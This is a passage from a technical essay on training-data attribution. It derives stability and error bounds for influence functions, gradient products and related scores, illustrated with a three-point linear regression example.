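L can be much larger than the true rate of change. In the three-point example, with the slope θ between 1 and 2, the formula gives L = 32 because B has the largest gradient and the largest smoothness constant, both 4. The test example (1, 2) has constants of at most 1, and using each example's own constants lowers the bound for B to 1·4 + 4·1 = 8. B's actual score, (θ − 2)(4θ − 4), changes at a rate of at most 4 in size over this range, because the two parts of the change have opposite signs and partly cancel.

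For TracIn with checkpoint step sizes η₁, …, η_K, the constant becomes 2Gβ(η₁ + … + η_K) if no checkpoint moves by more than d. If only the final checkpoint moves, the constant is 2Gβη_K.

Dividing by the gradient lengths, the usual remedy for outliers, removes the need to limit long gradients but requires that no gradient be shorter than some m > 0. The normalised gradients have length 1 and move by at most βd/m, so L = 2β/m. The bound fails for examples that the model fits almost perfectly, since their gradients are close to zero. With a single parameter, the normalised gradient is a sign. A's sign flips at a slope of 1, where the line passes through A, so its score jumps there and no finite L bounds the change.

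### Bounding the influence function

The influence score places the inverse Hessian between the two gradients:

τᵢ(θ) = t(θ)ᵀH(θ)⁻¹gᵢ(θ)

Two more assumptions must hold within δ of θ. First, the training objective J has curvature of at least μ in every direction, so its Hessian is invertible and the inverse stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1/μ. Second, the Hessian of J is Lipschitz with constant ρ. Unlike G and β, which apply to the individual losses, ρ applies to the whole objective.

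We can move from θ to θ′ by replacing one factor at a time. In the table, H′ stands for H(θ′) and H for H(θ).

| Factor replaced | Resulting change | Upper bound | Assumptions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gradient | [t(θ′) − t(θ)]ᵀH′⁻¹gᵢ(θ′) | βd · 1/μ · G | Smoothness, strong convexity, gradient length |
| Inverse Hessian | t(θ)ᵀ[H′⁻¹ − H⁻¹]gᵢ(θ′) | G · ρd/μ² · G | Lipschitz Hessian, strong convexity, gradient length |
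| Training gradient | t(θ)ᵀH⁻¹[gᵢ(θ′) − gᵢ(θ)] | G · 1/μ · βd | Smoothness, strong convexity, gradient length |

The middle row uses the identity

H′⁻¹ − H⁻¹ = H′⁻¹(H − H′)H⁻¹,

which we can check by multiplying out the right-hand side. Each inverse contributes a factor of at most 1/μ, and the difference between the Hessians contributes at most ρd. Adding the three rows gives

L = 2Gβ/μ + G²ρ/μ².

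The squared μ matters most when the objective is nearly flat. If the curvature in some direction rises from 0.1 to 0.11, its inverse falls from 10 to about 9.09, so a change of 0.01 in the Hessian changes its inverse by about 0.91.

L depends partly on the size of the scores. Repeating every training example once, for instance, halves L, because μ and ρ both double, but it also halves the influence scores. Dividing L by the largest possible influence score, G²/μ, gives a relative bound of 2β/G + ρ/μ. For gradient products, dividing the corresponding bound by their maximum, G², gives 2β/G. The inverse Hessian therefore adds ρ/μ to the relative bound.

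Damping replaces μ with μ + λ. If the matrix has no negative curvature, as with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the smallest curvature after damping is at least λ, even when μ is zero. The bound is then finite even for models whose Hessian has no inverse, although ρ must now describe how fast the Gauss-Newton Hessian changes. Increasing λ always lowers the bound but also shrinks the scores towards zero.

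The bound applies to the formula's value at θ′, but that value may not be a good estimate. The derivation of the influence function assumes that the parameters minimise the objective, and perturbed parameters generally don't.

The calculation is simpler for representer values if the features stay fixed and only the last layer changes. Suppose no feature vector is longer than R, and the derivative of the loss changes by at most b per unit change in the output.

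1. Moving the last layer by d moves an output by at most Rd.
2. The derivative of the loss then moves by at most bRd.
3. The inner product of two feature vectors is at most R², and the formula divides by the penalty λ.

This gives L = bR³/λ, so the penalty has the same effect as damping. For the three-point line at x = 1, B's representer value changes by 4/λ per unit of slope, which is 2 when λ = 2 and 40 when λ = 0.1.

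### Which derivatives a Stein-kernel score needs

HD-Explain's kernel depends on the parameters only through the vector s of log-probabilities and input gradients. A stability bound requires four limits:

- the base similarity k(a, b) is at most c₀ in size
- its gradients with respect to a and b are no longer than c₁
- s is no longer than S for any parameters within δ of θ
- s moves by at most Md when the parameters move by d.

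The first term of the kernel doesn't depend on the parameters, so it drops out. The second is k(a, b) times an inner product of two s vectors, and the same add-and-subtract step as before limits its change to 2c₀SMd. The third and fourth terms each contain s once and change by at most c₁Md. Together,

L = 2M(c₀S + c₁).

For the default similarity function, exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), c₀ is 1 and c₁ is about 0.86√γ.

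The limit S requires a bound on the input gradient of the log-probability. The limit M requires bounds on the mixed second derivative with respect to the input and the parameters, and on the first derivative of every log-probability with respect to the parameters. The resulting bound doesn't involve the Hessian of the training objective, so it doesn't need strong convexity or a Lipschitz Hessian.

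S also requires a limit on the log-probabilities themselves. The log-probability of a class falls without limit as the class becomes less likely, and is −13.8 at a probability of one in a million. The formula in the HD-Explain paper uses log-probabilities, but the paper's pseudocode stores probabilities, and a vector of probabilities that sum to 1 has a norm of at most 1. A program that follows the pseudocode could therefore have a much smaller constant than one that follows the formula.

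Statisticians impose similar conditions when they use Stein kernels to test whether data fit a family of distributions. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) requires densities that are differentiable once in the data and twice in the parameters. The assumptions of *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2025) imply that the kernel's derivative with respect to the parameters has a finite mean square, even when the derivative for each pair of data points is taken at the parameter value where it is largest in magnitude.

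Such an average gives a weaker guarantee than a single L that holds for every pair. If the mean squared constant is v, up to 1% of pairs could still have a constant above 10√v. Even this guarantee doesn't automatically apply to HD-Explain, because the method treats class labels as continuous numbers and the inputs as uniformly distributed. Sarvmaili and colleagues say these shortcuts don't generally carry over to goodness-of-fit tests.

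HD-Explain's scores can also jump, because HD-Explain uses the predicted class as the test image's label. If a tiny change in the parameters flips the prediction from cat to dog, the label changes abruptly, and so do the similarity k and the vector s. The bound above holds only if the predicted class is the same for all parameters within δ. This is guaranteed if each class probability changes by at most P per unit of parameter distance and the highest class probability exceeds the second highest by more than 2Pδ.

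### Why a short list needs a margin

A list of the k highest-scoring examples can't be Lipschitz in the parameters unless it never changes. We can represent the list as a vector with a 1 for each displayed example and a 0 for every other. Two different lists then differ by 1 in at least one entry. If we move the parameters continuously from a model with one list to a model with another, the list has to change somewhere along the way, and parameters on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close. The change in the list divided by the change in the parameters therefore has no upper limit, however small the Lipschitz constant L is for the scores.

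We can still guarantee that a particular list won't change. Let γ now be the gap between the lowest score on the list and the highest score off it. When the parameters move by at most δ, a displayed example loses at most Lδ and an undisplayed one gains at most Lδ. The displayed example therefore keeps a lead of at least γ − 2Lδ, and the list is unchanged if

γ > 2Lδ.

For gradient products, the condition becomes γ > 4Gβδ. It guarantees that the set of examples stays the same, but not their order. To guarantee the order too, every gap between neighbours on the list must exceed 2Lδ. Rescaling the scores multiplies γ and L by the same number, so it doesn't change the guaranteed radius γ/(2L). This makes the radius a fairer way to compare methods than L alone.

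*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) uses a similar combination for counterfactual explanations, which are changed inputs that receive a different prediction. Such an explanation becomes invalid if a small change to the network's parameters reverses the new prediction. The paper shows that the model's confidence in that prediction, together with its Lipschitz constant near the changed input, indicates how hard it is to reverse the prediction this way. Confidence serves as the margin, but the Lipschitz constant describes sensitivity to changes in the input rather than to the parameters.

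Wide gaps between neighbouring scores are rarer in large training sets. Gradient-product scores all lie between −G² and G², so the average gap among 50,000 examples is at most about G²/25,000. For that gap, the guaranteed radius is only G/(100,000β). Gaps near the top are often wider than average because few examples have extreme scores, but near-duplicate photographs can have almost equal scores anywhere in the ranking. Swapping one near-duplicate for another would hardly mislead a reader, but it still counts as a full change to the list.

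A longer list gives a guarantee that doesn't require a margin. Suppose we display every example whose score is no more than 2Lδ below the k-th highest score, the cut-off. A permitted change in the parameters moves each score by at most Lδ, so the original top k all still score at least the cut-off minus Lδ. Any example in the new top k must score at least this much too, so its original score was no more than 2Lδ below the cut-off. The longer list therefore contains the top k of every model within δ, but it can be much too long to read when many scores are close together.

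### Stability in the three-point example

At slope θ, the influence scores of A, B and C on the line's prediction at x = 1 are (θ − 1)/6, (4θ − 4)/6 and (θ − 3)/6. The Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, so it is 6 at every slope. The scores change at rates of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 per unit of slope, and L for the whole vector is the largest of these, 4/6.

| Slope θ | A (1, 1) | B (2, 2) | C (1, 3) | Largest in magnitude |
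|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.300 | +0.050 | +0.200 | −0.283 | C |
| 1.333 | +0.056 | +0.222 | −0.278 | C |
| 1.400 | +0.067 | +0.267 | −0.267 | B and C |
| 1.450 | +0.075 | +0.300 | −0.258 | B |

The general derivation gives these rates exactly if we use separate constants for each example. The first row of the earlier table is zero because the gradient of the prediction is always 1, and the second is zero because ρ = 0. Only the change in the training gradient remains, which is 1/6 for A and C and 4/6 for B. Sengupta and colleagues prove a corresponding result for changes in the input. Their bound on how much feature scores can change can't be improved in general, because a linear model with a linear explanation reaches it.

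Suppose a user sees only the point with the largest score in magnitude. Taking magnitudes doesn't increase L, since two magnitudes never differ by more than the signed scores do. C leads B by 0.056, so the margin condition guarantees that C stays first if the slope changes by less than 0.056/(2 × 4/6), or 0.042. This bound is cautious because it assumes that C's magnitude could fall as fast as B's rises. As the slope rises, the gap actually closes at a rate of 4/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so C stays first until the slope has risen by 0.067. If the slope falls instead, C stays first until the slope has fallen by 1.

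The tie occurs at a slope of 1.4, which is also the slope of the line refitted without A. Removing A, the point with the smallest influence score, can therefore change the parameters enough to make it unclear which example ranks first.

The result depends on the ranking rule. If the user sees the example with the highest signed score, B comes first and stays first however much the slope rises. A and B both score zero at a slope of 1, so B loses first place only if the slope falls below 1, a change of more than 0.333.

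To allow for changes of up to 0.1 in the slope, we can use the longer list. Here 2Lδ is 0.133, so the list includes C and B, the points whose scores are at least 0.144 in magnitude. The list contains the top point for every slope between 1.233 and 1.433.

With the correction that Wei and colleagues derived for models that haven't converged, the scores for this line equal those of the fully trained model at every value of θ. The corrected scores always refer to the minimum that further training would reach, so changing θ doesn't change them and their constant is L = 0.

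## Whether a stable explanation is a faithful one

For the three-point line, the corrected influence scores are the same at every slope, so L = 0. L is also 0 for an explanation that always shows A, whatever the model and the input, and for a search for the training images whose pixels are closest to the test image, because pixel distances don't depend on the model's parameters. L therefore doesn't distinguish the corrected scores, which correctly measure how the fitted line responds to a small reweighting of its data, from the other two explanations, which ignore the model.

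The margin condition doesn't separate stable explanations from faithful ones either. A fixed list keeps the same top examples however far the model's parameters move, so its guaranteed radius is unlimited. If we ranked attribution methods by stability alone, methods that ignore the model would tie for the highest rank.

Sengupta and colleagues found the same problem with scores on input features. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + drift), where drift is how much an explanation changes under a small variation, such as input noise or a move to the next training checkpoint. A constant explanation has no drift, so its index is the maximum of 1. In one experiment, they compared reliability over time with usefulness, measured by how well the top-ranked features predict the outcome.

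| Explanation | Reliability over time | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Based only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The most useful explanation was the least reliable. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and suggest combining the index with a test of usefulness. They also report that a method called MCIR has zero drift on three datasets, and note that this is true by construction. They describe MCIR as dependent on the model and the input, but its perfect index isn't evidence of that, because the constant explanation also has a perfect index.

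### Requiring a minimum amount of change

One remedy is to set a lower limit on how much an explanation changes, as well as an upper limit. Sengupta and colleagues do this with a condition they call local faithfulness. Write E(x) for the explanation of the output at x, and d for the difference between two explanations. There must be a number c > 0 such that, for every x′ close to x,

d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

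If the output changes, the explanation has to change at least in proportion. This rules out a constant explanation of any model whose output varies near x.

Sengupta and colleagues then prove that a locally faithful explanation can't be stable where the model's output jumps. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for incomes of at least £30,000 and 0 below that. Two applicants on either side of the threshold receive different outputs even if their incomes differ by only a penny, so their explanations must differ by at least c. Stability would require that difference to shrink to zero as the incomes get closer, but it can't fall below c. Stability therefore isn't always necessary for faithfulness.

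The theorem's scope is narrow because it concerns changes in the input, not the parameters, and the raw scores of most neural networks change continuously. Sengupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability away from the jumps, and they don't claim that reliable explanations are impossible in general.

An explanation can meet the condition and still not depend on the model, because the condition only compares different inputs. Suppose we explain the fitted line's prediction at x by listing the distances from x to the three training inputs. If x moves by a small amount h, each distance changes by h and the prediction changes by 4h/3. The condition therefore holds with c = 3/4, but the distances would be the same whatever the line's slope.

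For training-data attribution, we can instead apply the condition to the parameters. When the parameters change from θ to θ′, the score vector must change by at least c times the change in the output. Constant explanations and pixel distances now fail the condition. The ordinary influence scores for the line meet it, because B's score changes by 4/6 for each unit of change in the prediction at x = 1.

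Bad explanations can still satisfy the revised condition. Suppose we credit A with the whole prediction, so that its score is always θ and the scores of B and C are always zero. These scores change exactly as fast as the prediction, with L = 1 and c = 1, and they also add up to it. But removing A and refitting raises the prediction by 0.067, and nothing in the data justifies giving A all the credit.

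The condition also rejects a good explanation. The corrected influence scores are exactly right about small reweightings of the fully trained line, but they fail because they don't change with the slope.

### Comparing a trained model with a random one

An explanation passes a model randomisation test if it changes when random numbers replace the model's parameters. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test for saliency maps in 2018, and Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied it to explanations by training examples. They reasoned that a trained model and a random one work differently, so an explanation that is almost the same for both probably does not depend on the model.

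They tested logistic regression and neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, and repeated the following procedure ten times.

1. Train a model on part of the training data and choose 500 test inputs.
2. For each test input, score every training example with the trained model.
3. Score the same examples with a randomly initialised model.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A value close to zero is a pass.

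They also checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model had predicted, which measures plausibility.

| Score | Randomisation test | Top example in the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the inputs | Failed | 67% |
| Cosine similarity of last-layer features | Passed | 89% |
| Cosine similarity of features from all layers | Failed | 87% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37% |
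| Gradient product | Passed | 70% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% |

Similarity between inputs has a correlation of exactly 1 because it doesn't involve the model. Some of the scores based on hidden layers passed on CIFAR-10, with correlations near zero, but Hanawa and colleagues counted them as failures because their correlations were above 0.7 on handwritten digits and a table of vehicle data. Those correlations were probably high because layers with random parameters still tend to give similar inputs similar features.

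The randomization test rules out explanations that don't depend on the model's parameters, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Influence functions passed, although they kept selecting a few training examples with very large gradients, regardless of the test image's class. Even a program that scores each example by scrambling the digits of the parameters would pass, because its rankings for the trained and random models would be unrelated. Parameter stability rules this program out, because rounding the parameters would change all its scores.

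The result also depends on how researchers compare the two explanations. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of medical image classifiers, reports a saliency map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation. Yet the rank correlation between the two maps' patch scores was negative, and the overlap between their top tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is often high when every score is positive. For instance, the scores (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −1.

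Randomising the whole model can also hide which parts of it a method ignores. Sriram and Conati randomise one layer at a time. They write that guided backpropagation, a saliency method, failed the original test because it didn't respond to changes in the lower layers.

Randomisation tests are popular partly because they take little compute. Each needs only one extra model, which doesn't have to be trained. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) present the *quanda* software toolkit as a response to the limited work on evaluating training-data attribution. Its *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* notes that retraining isn't feasible for large experiments.

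However, the test checks whether scores depend on the current parameters, and scores don't need to depend on them to predict retraining accurately. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that, with 5,000 training and 500 test examples, TRAK scores computed on untrained, randomly initialised networks achieved non-trivial linear datamodeling scores. These TRAK scores also helped to find deliberately flipped labels. Even before training, the data and the network's architecture evidently contain some information about which examples will matter. Similar scores for trained and random networks therefore don't, on their own, show that a method predicts retraining badly.

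### Small changes and large changes

Scores can meet both the stability and randomisation requirements. Stability requires scores to stay nearly the same when the parameters move within a small distance δ. Randomisation requires scores to change, but it usually moves the parameters much further than δ. A score that changes by at most L for each unit of distance can still change a great deal over many units.

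The influence scores for the three-point line meet both requirements. C has the largest score by magnitude as long as the slope changes by less than 0.042. Replacing the fitted slope of 4/3 with a random slope of −1 changes the scores for A, B and C from +0.056, +0.222 and −0.278 to −0.333, −1.333 and −0.667, and the rank correlation between the two sets is −0.5. But a single random model can mislead, since a random slope of 5 would have given the same signed ranking as the fitted line. Every slope above 1 puts B first and C last.

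A stability guarantee can also cover too wide a range of models. If the guaranteed radius for a list of top examples is large enough to include an untrained model, that model would produce the same list, so training had no effect on which examples appear.

Some researchers run experiments in which explanations should stay similar across some models and change across others. *More Than Words* (2021) describes tests of text explanations that use a trained model, a second model trained in the same way from different initial parameters, and an untrained model. The first model's top-ranked items should overlap heavily with the second's and little with the untrained model's.

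This is a different kind of stability, since the two trained models may be too far apart for parameter stability to cover both. The requirement may also be wrong for training-data attribution. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) finds that the effects of training examples vary with the initial parameters and the composition of batches. A method that correctly reports each run's effects will then give different results across runs, as K and Søgaard's leave-one-out measurements did.

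### How far apart two models are

Whether a change counts as small depends on how we measure the distance between models. The earlier example of abx, where different parameters give the same function, extends to the rectified linear units in many neural networks. Take

f(x) = a max(0, bx).

As before, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for (a, b) give the same function, but at x = 1 the gradient product a² + b² is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second.

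The measured stability differs too. The product changes at a rate of up to 2.8 per unit of parameter distance at (1, 1), and up to 20 at (10, 0.1). Divided by the product itself, these rates are 1.4 and 0.2, so the second setting appears seven times as stable as the first. A difference in L between two models can therefore reflect how they store a function more than how well anyone has explained it.

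Lin and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance between functions. In the simplest version, the distance is the largest difference between the two models' outputs on any input, which is zero for these two settings. They distinguish two requirements for scores on input features. Weak implementation invariance requires equal scores for two models whose outputs are equal on every possible input. Strong implementation invariance requires equal scores even if the outputs are equal only on every realistic input.

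The difference matters because methods that remove features often fill the gaps with values that make the inputs unrealistic. Suppose two classifiers' probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, but only a tenth of the filled-in inputs are realistic. Lin and colleagues' bound on the difference between the classifiers' average predictions on the filled-in inputs is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 2, or about 1.8. The factor of 2 comes from a general limit on the size of the outputs. Since probabilities can never differ by more than 1, the bound is uninformative in this case.

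A similar rule for training-data attribution would limit the difference between two models' scores for each example to a constant times the distance between the functions the models compute. Models trained on the same data that compute the same function would then have to receive the same scores. The training data must stay fixed because relabelling A, B and C can leave the line unchanged even when every score should change.

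Gradient products break this rule, as the values 2 and 100.01 show. Influence functions come closer to following it. Suppose the training inputs are again 1, 2 and 1. The Gauss-Newton Hessian has curvature 6(a² + b²) in the one direction that changes the function, and none in the other. If we invert the Hessian only in the first direction, the factor a² + b² cancels, so both settings give the same scores. Damping restores some of the difference. With λ = 1, each training example's error times its input is multiplied by 0.154 for the first setting and 0.166 for the second, compared with 0.167 for both without damping.

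HD-Explain's scores depend only on the classifier's probabilities and how they change with the input, so two classifiers that compute the same function get the same scores. But the scores can differ a lot between two functions whose outputs are close. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1. A stability bound for HD-Explain would need a distance between functions that compares their slopes as well as their outputs.

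The rule that two models computing the same function should have the same scores is right if the scores should measure the effect of retraining from scratch, because the current parameters don't affect that result. It is wrong if they should measure the effect of continuing training from the current parameters. With a training example at x = 1 and y = 2, one gradient step of size 0.001 raises the prediction at x = 1 by 0.002 from the first setting and by 0.1 from the second, so the second model is fifty times as sensitive. Gradient products reflect this difference correctly, and any method that gave both models the same score would be wrong about at least one of them.

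### Changing the attributions without changing the predictions

If the same function can have different scores, a developer can choose which scores an auditor sees. Lin and colleagues review earlier work in which researchers altered neural networks to produce gradient-based feature explanations of their choice. Other researchers modified models to hide the models' use of sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, two methods that work by removing features.

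We can do something similar to training-data attribution with two hidden units and four parameters:

f(u, v) = a₁ max(0, b₁u) + a₂ max(0, b₂v)

Suppose the test input is (1, 1), and the training set includes P at (2, 1) and Q at (1, 3). The table compares their output gradients with the test input's, first when all four parameters are 1, and then when we change one unit's a and b from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

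| Parameters | Product, P | Product, Q | Cosine, P | Cosine, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 6 | 8 | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| First unit rescaled | 202.02 | 106.01 | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| Second unit rescaled | 104.01 | 302.03 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

Rescaling the first unit moves P ahead of Q in the gradient products, and rescaling the second unit moves Q ahead of P in cosine similarity, the score that Hanawa and colleagues recommend. The model's predictions are the same in every row, so no test of its outputs could reveal the change. If the model's errors on P and Q are equal, the ranking by products of loss gradients reverses in the same way.

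Parameter stability doesn't protect against this change, because the developer moves the parameters a distance of about nine, well beyond a small δ. All three versions can have stable scores within their own neighbourhoods. An auditor could undo the change by rescaling each unit until its a and b are equal in size before computing scores, but this wouldn't undo changes that also alter the function slightly. An auditor with the original training procedure and data could retrain from scratch, which the developer's change wouldn't affect.

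### Agreement with a stated set of interventions

None of these tests compares an explanation with the effect of intervening on the model or its data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison in its definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it must meet two conditions.

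- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the states that the interventions create. For example, hiding a word is a valid intervention if the model saw hidden words during training.

Madsen and colleagues designed the definition for scores on input words and on concepts inside the model. Their language model, Steerling-8B, also retrieves training examples, but they claim only that the model represents these examples similarly to its output, not that the examples influenced training. The definition still applies naturally to training-data attribution if the interventions change the dataset. Validity is then less of a problem, since retraining fits a model to each altered dataset.

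For the three-point line, one family of interventions might remove a single point and refit. Another might reduce a single point's weight by 10% and refit, which changes the prediction at x = 1.

| Point with 10% less weight | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | +0.0056 | +0.0056 |
| B (2, 2) | +0.0222 | +0.0238 |
| C (1, 3) | −0.0278 | −0.0282 |

The influence scores match the effects of the 10% reductions to within 0.002, and C does have the largest effect. Under full removal, B has the largest effect, and its score is off by 0.444, the largest error. The scores are therefore faithful for 10% reductions but not for full removal at any tolerance between 0.002 and 0.444.

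The tolerance has to be small compared with the effects. Scores of zero for every point would match the effects of all the 10% reductions to within 0.03, so a loose tolerance would again allow an explanation that doesn't depend on the model.

Another choice is how to combine the results of several interventions. Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness test into the comparisons it makes, the rule for assessing each comparison and the rule for combining the assessments. They exclude tests that retrain the model, which would need a more general framework, but those tests involve the same choices. For full removal in the three-point example, the largest error is 0.444 and the average error is 0.170, yet the influence scores' rank correlation over two-point subsets is a perfect 1. Reporting only one of these numbers therefore involves a choice about which errors matter.

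Stability becomes useful once someone has tested agreement. Suppose the scores at θ predict the actual effects to within ξ, and neither copy's effects differ from the other's by more than L*δ when the parameters move by at most δ. Each score moves by at most Lδ, so the largest error for the second copy is at most

ξ + Lδ + L*δ.

If the effects come from retraining from scratch, they are the same for both copies, so L* is zero. If rounding moves the slope of the three-point line by 0.03, the influence scores' error for full removal rises from 0.444 to at most 0.464. An auditor who has tested one copy can therefore bound the error for the other without retraining again. For a constant explanation, the bound shows only that the error will be no larger than for the first copy.

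## What smoothness assumptions prove about the effect of retraining

An auditor can find the tolerance ξ for a set of attribution scores by retraining the model and comparing the scores with the measured effects. For some models, the auditor can derive ξ from a proof instead. The assumptions that limited how much scores change with the parameters also limit the gap between an influence estimate and the true leave-one-out effect.

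### Deriving the error bound

Let g and h be the gradient and Hessian of the removed example's loss at θ̂, and let J₋ be the training objective without that example. At θ̂, the gradient of J₋ is −g, because ∇J(θ̂) = 0, and its Hessian is H − h. The influence function moves the parameters by H⁻¹g, whereas a Newton step, which goes to the minimum of the quadratic approximation to J₋, moves them by (H − h)⁻¹g.

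Suppose every example's gradient has norm at most G and every loss is β-smooth. Suppose also that J and J₋ have curvature of at least μ and μ₋, respectively, in every direction, and that the Hessian of J₋ is ρ-Lipschitz.

1. The Newton step minus the influence step is (H − h)⁻¹hH⁻¹g. Its length is at most βG/(μμ₋).
2. If the Hessian of J₋ were constant, its gradient would be zero after the Newton step. With a Lipschitz Hessian, the remaining gradient has length at most ρ/2 times the squared length of the step. The step is no longer than G/μ₋, so the remaining gradient is at most ρG²/(2μ₋²).
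3. By strong convexity, a point where the gradient of J₋ has length r lies within r/μ₋ of the minimum. The Newton step therefore ends within ρG²/(2μ₋³) of the retrained parameters.

Adding the two distances gives

error in the parameters ≤ βG/(μμ₋) + ρG²/(2μ₋³).

J is a sum over n examples, so its curvature usually grows with n. If μ and μ₋ are at least cn and ρ is at most rn, the bound becomes

(1/n²)(βG/c² + rG²/(2c³)).

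We bound the error in an output by multiplying the parameter error bound by the output's Lipschitz constant. If the output isn't linear in the parameters, the chain rule adds another error of order 1/n². Removing an example moves the parameters by at most G/μ₋, which is of order 1/n. For an example whose effect is close to that size, the relative error shrinks like 1/n. If the effect is of order 1/n², the bound doesn't guarantee that the estimated effect has the right sign.

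| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Gradient length at most G | Limits how hard the removal pushes the parameters |
| Smoothness β | Limits how much curvature disappears with the example |
| Lipschitz Hessian ρ | Keeps the curvature nearly constant between the old and new minimum |
| Strong convexity μ, μ₋ | Ensures a single minimum and turns a leftover gradient into a distance |

The 1/n² rate depends mostly on strong convexity. If the data leave some direction flat and only a fixed penalty adds curvature there, μ and μ₋ stay the same as n grows. The first part of the bound then stops shrinking, and the second grows with n.

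*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general bound that covers any reweighting of the data. It also relaxes the limit on gradients by requiring only that the average squared gradient stay bounded. This helps with squared error and normally distributed data, where the average squared gradient settles down as more data arrive but the largest gradient keeps growing. Under this weaker condition, the guaranteed rate slows from 1/n² to 1/n.

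The theorem bounds the error by 2qC²s². C is the largest factor by which the inverse of the average Hessian can stretch a vector, and q equals 1 for a constant Hessian and is larger otherwise. The number s is an upper limit on how much the reweighting changes the average gradient and the average Hessian anywhere in the permitted range of parameters. For the three-point line with slopes between 1 and 2, the bound is s²/2. This is 0.056 for removing A and 0.222 for removing C, about five and four times the actual errors, respectively. The theorem applies here only if s is at most 1, which is half the average curvature, so it doesn't cover removing B, where s = 4/3.

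All these results assume that training has reached a minimum. In an experiment on gene expression in mice, Giordano and colleagues found that common optimisers often stopped while the gradients were still fairly large, and the approximation did not work well at those points.

### Why the estimate for B is wrong

The Hessian of the least-squares objective is constant, so ρ = 0 and the second part of the bound is zero. The influence function's error for B is still 0.444, which exactly equals the first part of the bound with β = 4, G = 4/3, μ = 6 and μ₋ = 2. The whole error comes from keeping B's own curvature in the Hessian. A Newton step removes that curvature and gives the true effect.

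This mistake matters less in a larger dataset. In the table, we copy each of the three points several times and then remove one copy of B.

| Copies of each point | Influence estimate | Actual effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2222 | 0.6667 | 0.4444 |
| 10 | 0.02222 | 0.02381 | 0.00159 |
| 100 | 0.002222 | 0.002237 | 0.000015 |

Between the last two rows, the dataset grows tenfold and the error shrinks about a hundredfold. The influence function underestimates the true effect by a fraction equal to the removed point's share of the curvature. That share falls from 2/3 to 1/15 to 1/150.

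Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive the matching correction for linear classifiers with many parameters. Dividing the influence estimate by

1 − φ″ · xᵀH⁻¹x

gives the Newton estimate, where φ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output and x is the removed input. The same algebra works for least squares, where φ″ = 1. The correction multiplies the estimates for A and C by 1.2 and the estimate for B by 3, which puts B ahead of C. For a single example, it never changes the sign. It needs only one extra number per example, since H⁻¹ stays the same.

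Papers differ in which of the two estimates they call the influence function. Sun and Valaee define it with the removed data's curvature subtracted from the Hessian, and treat using the full Hessian as a further approximation for small removals. For B, their definition gives 0.667 and Koh and Liang's gives 0.222, so a report on the accuracy of "influence functions" should state which Hessian it uses.

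### Removing groups

For a group of k examples, both g and h can be k times as large, so the first part of the error bound grows with k². If k stays fixed while n grows, the error shrinks like 1/n². If the group is a fixed fraction of the data, the k² cancels the n² and the bound doesn't shrink. The usual linear datamodeling score involves removing half the training set, so these guarantees give little reason to expect accurate predictions for groups that large.

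Removing pairs of points from the three-point example shows what can go wrong. The Newton step is again exact, so one column gives both the Newton estimate and the result of retraining.

| Points removed | Sum of influence estimates | Newton step and actual change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.278 | +1.667 | 6 |
| A and C | −0.222 | −0.333 | 1.5 |
| B and C | −0.056 | −0.333 | 6 |

The last two removals have the same effect, but their influence estimates differ by a factor of four. The ratio depends on how much curvature remains after the points are removed. With more parameters, the estimate for a group can have the wrong sign, as it does in synthetic data that Koh and colleagues constructed.

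On real data, they found that estimated and actual effects agreed much better than the theory guarantees. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and, for each dataset, built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. To make the test hard, they chose groups of similar or highly influential examples. Influence estimates usually understated the effect of removing a group, sometimes by a lot, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

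The Newton step was far more accurate than the influence function on most of the datasets where Koh and colleagues computed it. So most of the influence function's error in those models came from keeping the removed group's curvature, as it does for B. But each group's Newton step requires a new matrix inversion, which takes a lot of computation when there are many groups to test. Koh and colleagues do not explain why the correlations were so high, or establish whether they would also be high for neural networks.

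### Certified data removal

If a Newton step comes close enough to retraining, it could replace retraining when someone asks a company to delete their data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) develops such a procedure for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty of (λn/2)‖w‖² on the weights w. The penalty guarantees that the curvature grows with n.

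They bound the gradient that remains after the Newton step, measured on the remaining data:

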